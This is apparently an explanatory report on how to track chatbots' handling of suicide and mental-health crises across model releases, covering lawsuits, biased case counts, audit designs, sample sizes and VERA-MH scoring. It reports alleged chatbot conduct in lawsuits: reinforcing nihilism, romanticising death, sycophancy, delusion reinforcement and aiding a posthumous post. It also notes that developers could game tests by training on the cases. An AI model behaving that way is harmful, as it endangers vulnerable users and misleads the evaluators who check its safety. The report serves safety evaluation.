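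The third suit probably involves a later model than GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, began discussing Stoic philosophy with ChatGPT in January 2026 and died by suicide on 22 April. His parents say the chatbot led him towards nihilism over three months and reinforced harmful ideas about death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They say that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that on the night he died it helped him schedule a social media post to appear after his death.

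OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, so if Mathias was using the ordinary app, he was talking to a newer model in March and April. Neither his family's lawyers nor LBCI names the model. The alleged failures resemble those that testers still find in recent models, which tend to miss danger that builds up slowly or appears in a practical request. But the account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and no court has examined it yet.

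### Why case counts can mislead

Cases can take months to surface. Mathias Habib's parents sued almost six months after his death. Sophie Rottenberg's family did not learn that she had confided in ChatGPT until months after she died, when a friend asked to see her laptop. Her parents decided not to sue, so a count of lawsuits would leave her out.

The delay between a death and a lawsuit makes newer models look safer than they are. Suppose an old model and a new one each contribute to 20 deaths that eventually lead to lawsuits, and families file half of these suits within a year of the death. A year after the deaths involving the new model, a count would show 10 suits against it and perhaps all 20 against the old one, although both models did equal harm.

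Publicity distorts the count of known cases too. After the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, other bereaved families had a reason to look through chat logs and a legal argument to follow, which alone could have raised the count. Attention to GPT-4o may also make lawyers more willing to take cases about that model than about its successors.

The number of cases for each model also depends on how much people used it. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months, longer than any of its successors had been by late 2026. A fair comparison would divide each model's cases by the number of crisis conversations people had with it, which only OpenAI can count.

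A death after a conversation with a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot contributed. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. That would be 80,000 deaths a year among 800 million users and 120,000 among 1.2 billion. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, so the number of troubling conversation logs could grow with the user base even if ChatGPT never made anyone worse.

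The known deaths are also too few to show a trend. If the true average were seven a year and every death became known, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 2 to 13 the following year, so the risk could halve without anyone noticing.

Medical records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a lawsuit, but they have other gaps. AI psychosis is not a recognised diagnosis, so there is no standard label to search for, and a clinician who never asks about chatbots will have nothing to record. Au Yeung and colleagues cite early work on health records suggesting that chatbots may have worsened some patients' existing conditions, including eating disorders. They want clinicians to ask routinely about patients' use of technology, and regulators to log harms from AI as they do the side effects of medicines. That would improve the data but cause a misleading rise in recorded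 cases at first. If clinicians went from asking 5% of patients to asking 50%, they would find about ten times as many cases even if the amount of harm hadn't changed.

The Human Line Project has collected almost 450 cases from 31 countries, the largest collection outside the companies. Most involve ChatGPT, which is unsurprising given how many people use it. Because people submit their own stories, the collection can show what happens in these conversations but not how common they are or whether they are becoming rarer.

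### People who get help

The formula measures only harm, but more crisis conversations also mean more chances to help. Suppose again that crisis conversations triple from one million to three million while failures rise from 40,000 to 60,000. If one conversation in ten leads someone to seek care they otherwise wouldn't have, the number of people helped this way rises from 100,000 to 300,000. Helping some users doesn't make up for another's death, but a company or regulator that looked only at the growing number of failures might restrict a service that was saving lives.

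Many people who turn to chatbots have few alternatives. According to McBain, about 40% of American teenagers with depression get no formal care. The KFF poll found that uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI for mental health advice. For someone who can't afford a therapist, the alternative to an imperfect chatbot may be no help at all.

It is much harder to say how often chatbots help. About 90% of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked for such advice found it at least somewhat helpful. But the ratings of Claude conversations suggest that people can be pleased with replies that harm them. McBain says nobody knows how a general chatbot compares with a human therapist for people with the same condition. Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for mental health support, has improved users' symptoms in evaluations, but McBain warns against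 assuming that ChatGPT or Claude would do the same.

Some people may also use a chatbot in place of better help. In the KFF poll, nearly 60% of adults who had used one for mental health did not follow up with a professional. Some may have got all the help they needed, some may have had no professional to see, and others may have put off care they could have had. Only the last group is clearly worse off, and the poll doesn't show how large it is.

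### Users who move to less safe products

A safer model reduces harm only among the people who use it. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, treated GPT-4o as a confidante and called it Juniper. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it a few days later. Gordon went back to it with relief, according to Spider's Web's *ChatGPT miał zabić człowieka. Zarzuty są naprawdę ciężkie* (2026), and the chatbot told him that it had felt the break too.

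Gordon died by suicide that November. His mother's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and rewrote his favourite childhood book as a farewell poem, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. The exchange ended in late October, several weeks after OpenAI updated GPT-5 and began routing distressed users of older models to it. If the suit's account is right, either the router failed to detect the danger or the safer model failed as well.

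Other users may leave for a different company's product. Even if ChatGPT's failure rate fell by 65%, from 10% to 3.5%, the overall rate would be back to about 10% if about 12% of crisis conversations moved to an app that fails in 60% of such conversations. One case like Gordon's shows that people do return to an older model they are attached to, but it doesn't show how many switch companies.

Competitors' growth can add to total harm even if nobody leaves ChatGPT. Google says a billion people a month use its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI in autumn 2025, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. These monthly counts aren't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly one, but they are large enough that we can't tell from OpenAI's failure rate alone whether harm from chatbots is growing.

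OpenAI could measure part of the displacement from its own records. When it withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, it could see how many of the model's regular users stopped using ChatGPT in the following weeks, compared with similar users of other models. It would have to survey the people who left to learn whether they had moved to another chatbot, turned to other people or stopped talking about their problems.

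## How can crisis handling be tracked across model releases?

Testers can track crisis handling by giving each new model the same cases as its predecessors, both in the consumer app and through the API, and checking the results against real conversations. No published test does all of this yet. Many use too few conversations to detect rare failures, and in some, the testers couldn't determine which version of a model they had reached.

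### Four designs

| Design | What stays the same for every model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scripts | Every message from the user | How the chatbot's replies would change what the user writes |
| Adaptive simulated users | The user's character and history | Ways in which real people differ from the simulation |
| Replayed transcripts | Real users' messages and the replies they originally got | Where the tested model would have led the conversation |
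| Live monitoring | Nothing | Dangers the detector overlooks, and changes in who uses the chatbot |

When two models are tested with the same script, any difference between their results comes from the models or from chance. But if a chatbot asks a scripted user whether he is thinking of suicide, his next message ignores the question. A simulated user can answer it, so a chatbot that calms him early will face easier messages later. Simulated users are more realistic, but they also make results vary more from run to run.

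Replaying transcripts can help predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) reports that OpenAI's method, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in recent chats, gave better estimates than deliberately difficult cases did. Outsiders can't see those chats, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024.

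Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. An automated judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, including failures on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The failure rates differed from those in ChatGPT's real traffic by a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but an error that large could hide a failure rate halving between two releases. The method also ranked the five models only moderately well within each category (an average correlation of 0.57). About two thirds of the conversations had only one or two user messages, so they provide little evidence about crises that build up slowly.

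Live monitoring avoids the problem of realism, but comparisons over time can easily become unreliable. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 10,000 conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash from each of two months, September and December 2025. They ran an automated judge on each conversation four times, and psychologists reviewed those that the judge flagged but Ash's own detector had missed. The psychologists found three mentions of non-suicidal self-injury that had not led to any crisis resources, or 0.38% of the sessions the judge flagged. The true number may be higher, because nobody reviewed conversations that both the judge and the detector had missed.

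The threshold for sending a conversation to the psychologists also rose, from one flag in four readings in September to three flags in four in December. The psychologists could therefore have found fewer failures in December even if Ash hadn't changed.

A change in who uses a chatbot, or how they use it, can also create a false trend. Suppose a chatbot fails in 2% of crisis conversations where the user states the danger openly and 10% of those where the user only hints at it. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall failure rate is 6%. If open statements grow to 80% of crisis conversations, the rate falls to 3.6% without any improvement in the model. An auditor can correct for this by reporting the two rates separately or by averaging them with the same weights for every release.

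### The Princeton audit

Testing a consumer app often means copying messages by hand. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton-led team did this for 28 conversations and ran another 28 through the API. Half of each set used GPT-4o and half GPT-5 Instant. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, played a trusting user who latches on to ideas. Each conversation lasted 20 turns and began with one of the same 14 opening messages, including five about psychosis or mania and five about conspiracies.

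Two research assistants graded every reply for four bad behaviours and four good ones, rating the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. A reply could contain several instances, so its total could be much higher than 3.

| Average score per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
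| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All good behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was 3.3 times GPT-5's in the ChatGPT app but 6.5 times in the API. Testing only the API would therefore have made the improvement look about twice as large as it was in the app. Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API, so its figures may also exaggerate how much ChatGPT improved.

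In the app, the two models referred users to help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth reply and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is better for a user whose condition is getting worse.

The team also compared its API results for GPT-5 with those of Spiral-Bench, an automated test that had used the same opening messages in August 2025. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By early October the balance had reversed, although the model's API name was still "gpt-5-chat-latest". An automated judge scored both sets of results. The human graders found a smaller margin in October, with about 2.6 times as much good behaviour as bad.

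The team concludes that benchmark results are of little use if a company can change a model without changing its name. But OpenAI documents the name tested here as a pointer to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, and the company updated GPT-5 for users in distress on 3 October. That update probably caused the reversal. If so, the result is also evidence from outside OpenAI that the update worked, at least through the API.

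The audit is small, with only five conversations per model and interface that began with psychosis or mania. The team used temporary chats, so memory did not affect the results.

### When the app and the API differ

Transluce found that current apps are generally no safer than the API, apart from crisis banners. This is compatible with the Princeton results, where the clear gap between app and API was in the older GPT-4o. For GPT-5, chance could explain the difference in bad behaviour between the two.

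Routing may explain part of GPT-4o's gap. By late September 2025, ChatGPT was sending some sensitive messages from GPT-4o to safer models, and the Princeton team saw no sign that the API did the same. If the app tests came after routing began, another model may have written some of the replies that the graders credited to GPT-4o. An app's safeguards also have less to correct once a developer trains the model itself to handle crises better.

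Results from a chatbot's app and API can also differ because the two tests used different models. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to get chatbots to produce harmful content in six categories, only some of them related to crises. They succeeded in 62% of attempts through ChatGPT's API and 38% in its app. But the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the app's safeguards had helped. For Gemini, the figures were 62% through the API and 67% in the app, but with about 60 attempts each, that difference could easily be chance.

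API tests remain useful because other companies build products on the API, but they can't replace tests of the app. Anthropic gave a similar warning when it tested OpenAI's models through the API.

### How many conversations are enough?

A test with no failures doesn't show that a model never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

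highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of conversations

A model that doesn't fail in 300 conversations could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%, and one that doesn't fail in 3,000 could have a rate of up to about 0.1%. Transluce ran roughly 650 conversations per model variant, so a variant that never endorsed suicide in them could still do so in nearly 0.5% of such conversations.

Comparing two models takes more data, because chance affects both results. For an 80% probability of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of conversations each model needs is about:

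7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the older and newer model.

| Fall in the failure rate | Conversations needed per model |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | about 23,500 |

Each row halves the failure rate, but the sample needed to detect that halving grows tenfold when failures are ten times rarer. Safer models are therefore harder to compare, and a test that easily distinguished GPT-4o from its successors may be too small to distinguish the successors from each other.

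Tracking failures in ordinary traffic requires far larger samples. OpenAI predicted that 2.7 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking would be unacceptable on self-harm. To detect whether that rate had halved, a study would need about 1.7 million replies per model, which is more than the number of conversations in WildChat. OpenAI has enough traffic to do this, but outsiders have to focus on conversations where failures are more likely.

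Repeated conversations with the same simulated users add less information than the same number of conversations with different users. If an auditor runs each of 100 simulated users 23 times, and results for the same user have a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,300 conversations provide about as much information as 720 independent ones. Testing both models on the same users recovers some of the lost precision, but adding new users is better.

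### How VERA-MH scores a conversation

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) created its 100 simulated users with help from clinicians. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. The team recommends running two conversations with each user, for up to 30 turns. A simulated user can end a conversation early if the chatbot seems unhelpful.

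An automated judge then scores the conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and stays within the limits of an AI. It rates each dimension as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful, or not relevant.

The judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about specific faults, starting with the most serious in each dimension. The first "yes" sets the rating for that dimension and ends its questions. If a man says his family would be better off without him, and the chatbot expresses concern and gives him a helpline number but never asks about suicide, it could pass on guiding him to care but fail on asking about the risk. Developers can see from the answers which question the chatbot failed, so they know what to fix.

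Breaking the judgement into small questions seems to improve agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians independently rated the same simulated conversations, and Belli and colleagues compared the automated judge with the clinicians' consensus. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.77 between clinicians and at least 0.77 between their consensus and the judge. This is considerably higher than the 0.566 for the judge in DelusionEval, although the two tests measured different behaviours.

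The scoring could mislead someone comparing releases because the judge stops at the first fault. A new model that removes two of three equally serious faults in one dimension gets the same rating as the old one. Belli and colleagues note that a tester can set the judge to go through every question instead.

The other problem is that VERA-MH leaves "not relevant" conversations out of its percentages. Suppose an older model has 160 relevant conversations on guiding users to care and fails in 40 of them, or 25%. Its successor asks about suicide more often, so more low-risk users say they aren't suicidal, and only 100 conversations remain relevant. If it fails in 30 of those, its failure rate rises to 30% even though it has failed fewer users. An auditor should publish the counts as well as the percentages.

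The recommended 200 conversations include 20 with users who are not at risk. Even if a chatbot handled the other 180 perfectly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that testing one provider costs about $220. At that rate, 2,300 conversations would cost roughly $2,500, so running costs aren't the main obstacle to a bigger test. Writing enough new simulated users and paying clinicians to check the results would probably cost more.

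VERA-MH also leaves out the app, memory and languages other than English. Belli and colleagues' main comparison covers one flagship model from each of four developers, so it compares companies rather than successive releases.

### An audit for every release

An auditor should first record exactly what is being tested. Through the API, the auditor should use a dated version instead of a name that points to the latest one. In the app, the auditor should record the date and any model label, and run the tests while the model is still available. Repeating a small set of conversations every week would reveal large unannounced changes, as the reversal in GPT-5's behaviour was big enough to show up in 14 conversations.

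The test cases should include a fixed public core and a hidden set that the auditor replaces for each round of testing. If the failure rate on the core falls from 20% to 5%, the new model may have improved, or its developer may have trained it on those cases. To find out, the auditor can give both models the new hidden cases. If the older model fails on 20% of them and the newer one on 14%, only 6 of the 15 percentage points probably reflect general improvement. This comparison requires developers to keep old versions available for testing after withdrawing them from public use.

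Each audit should also rescore old transcripts with the current judge. Suppose last year's judge found failures in 20% of an older model's conversations, and this year's judge finds them in 10% of the new model's. If this year's judge finds failures in only 14% of the old transcripts, the like-for-like drop is from 14% to 10%, and the rest of the apparent improvement came from a more lenient judge. Using several judges makes the results depend less on any one of them. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to teenagers with anxiety or depression, used three models as judges and checked them against human ratings. It also found that replies covered fewer of the recommended points when symptoms were severe, so an audit of mostly moderate cases would make chatbots look better than they are in a crisis.

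Clinicians should grade a random sample of conversations, including ones the judge passed, without knowing which model wrote the replies. Suppose the judge finds failures in 100 of 2,300 conversations and passes the other 2,200. If clinicians read 300 of the passed conversations and find three failures, the judge has probably missed about 22 in all. The auditor should make this correction separately for each model, since newer models may fail in ways that judges miss more often.

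Some test conversations need to run for hundreds of messages, with memory both on and off. One of the Character.AI therapist chatbots that Hengesbach and Winters tested gave a plan for stopping medication only after about 100 messages. Auditors should test companion apps with the same cases as general assistants, although they may have to identify an app's version by date alone.

Finally, an audit should check whether better scores go with better outcomes for users. When a developer releases a model gradually, it could choose at random who gets the new version first, then ask consenting users in both groups about their health some weeks later. With further consent, researchers could also check these users' hospital records. Suppose 2% of users who discuss suicide go to hospital for self-harm within three months. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 10,800 such users of each version,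 so this part of the audit would need a very large developer or several smaller ones.

### Access, independence and privacy

Outsiders can run most of the simulated tests without a developer's permission, but they need it for live monitoring. Sheahan and Carroll point out that user privacy usually prevents AI companies from sharing real conversations, which leaves the most informative evidence with those companies. A partial solution is to publish descriptions of the conversations instead. Transluce has released a privacy-preserving dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which other researchers could use to make their simulated users more realistic. Digital Trends reports that Transluce also plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

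Alternatively, the auditor could write the definitions and the developer could run them on its own traffic, returning only totals. To check those totals, the auditor could, with the developer's agreement, hold 200 simulated crisis conversations through ordinary accounts without revealing which ones they were. If the developer's detector found 150 of them, it would be missing about a quarter. It could miss a larger share of real crises, since simulated ones may be easier to recognise. The developer would also have to ensure that the test didn't set off an emergency response meant for a real person.

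Requiring consent protects privacy but can bias the results. The Ash conversations came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and someone who feels paranoid about surveillance is probably less likely to agree. Small totals can identify people, so an auditor should combine rare categories before publishing them.

An auditor has to send hidden test cases to the developer's servers to get the chatbot's replies, so the developer could see the cases and train on them. A contract can forbid this, but replacing the cases after each audit is safer.

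Closer access can make an evaluator more dependent on the developer it evaluates. Transluce needed agreements with three developers to compare apps with APIs, and other developers could avoid that scrutiny by not signing one. An evaluator is also less likely to publish an unwelcome result if the developer can end its access or delay its report. Access agreements should let the developer correct factual errors and protect users' data, but not veto the findings.

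Evaluators can have commercial interests too. Most of the VERA-MH team works at Spring Health, a mental health company. The code is open, so others can check the test. But Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a company reporting its own scores could choose its highest-scoring run. An independent body would have to confirm the version and settings.

Governments have begun to support outside testing. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, represents nine countries and the European Union and calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* goes further and recommends designated independent evaluators, compulsory access for outside auditors and a duty for developers to report their safety results. Compulsory access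 would matter most for companies without good results, since they have the least reason to volunteer.
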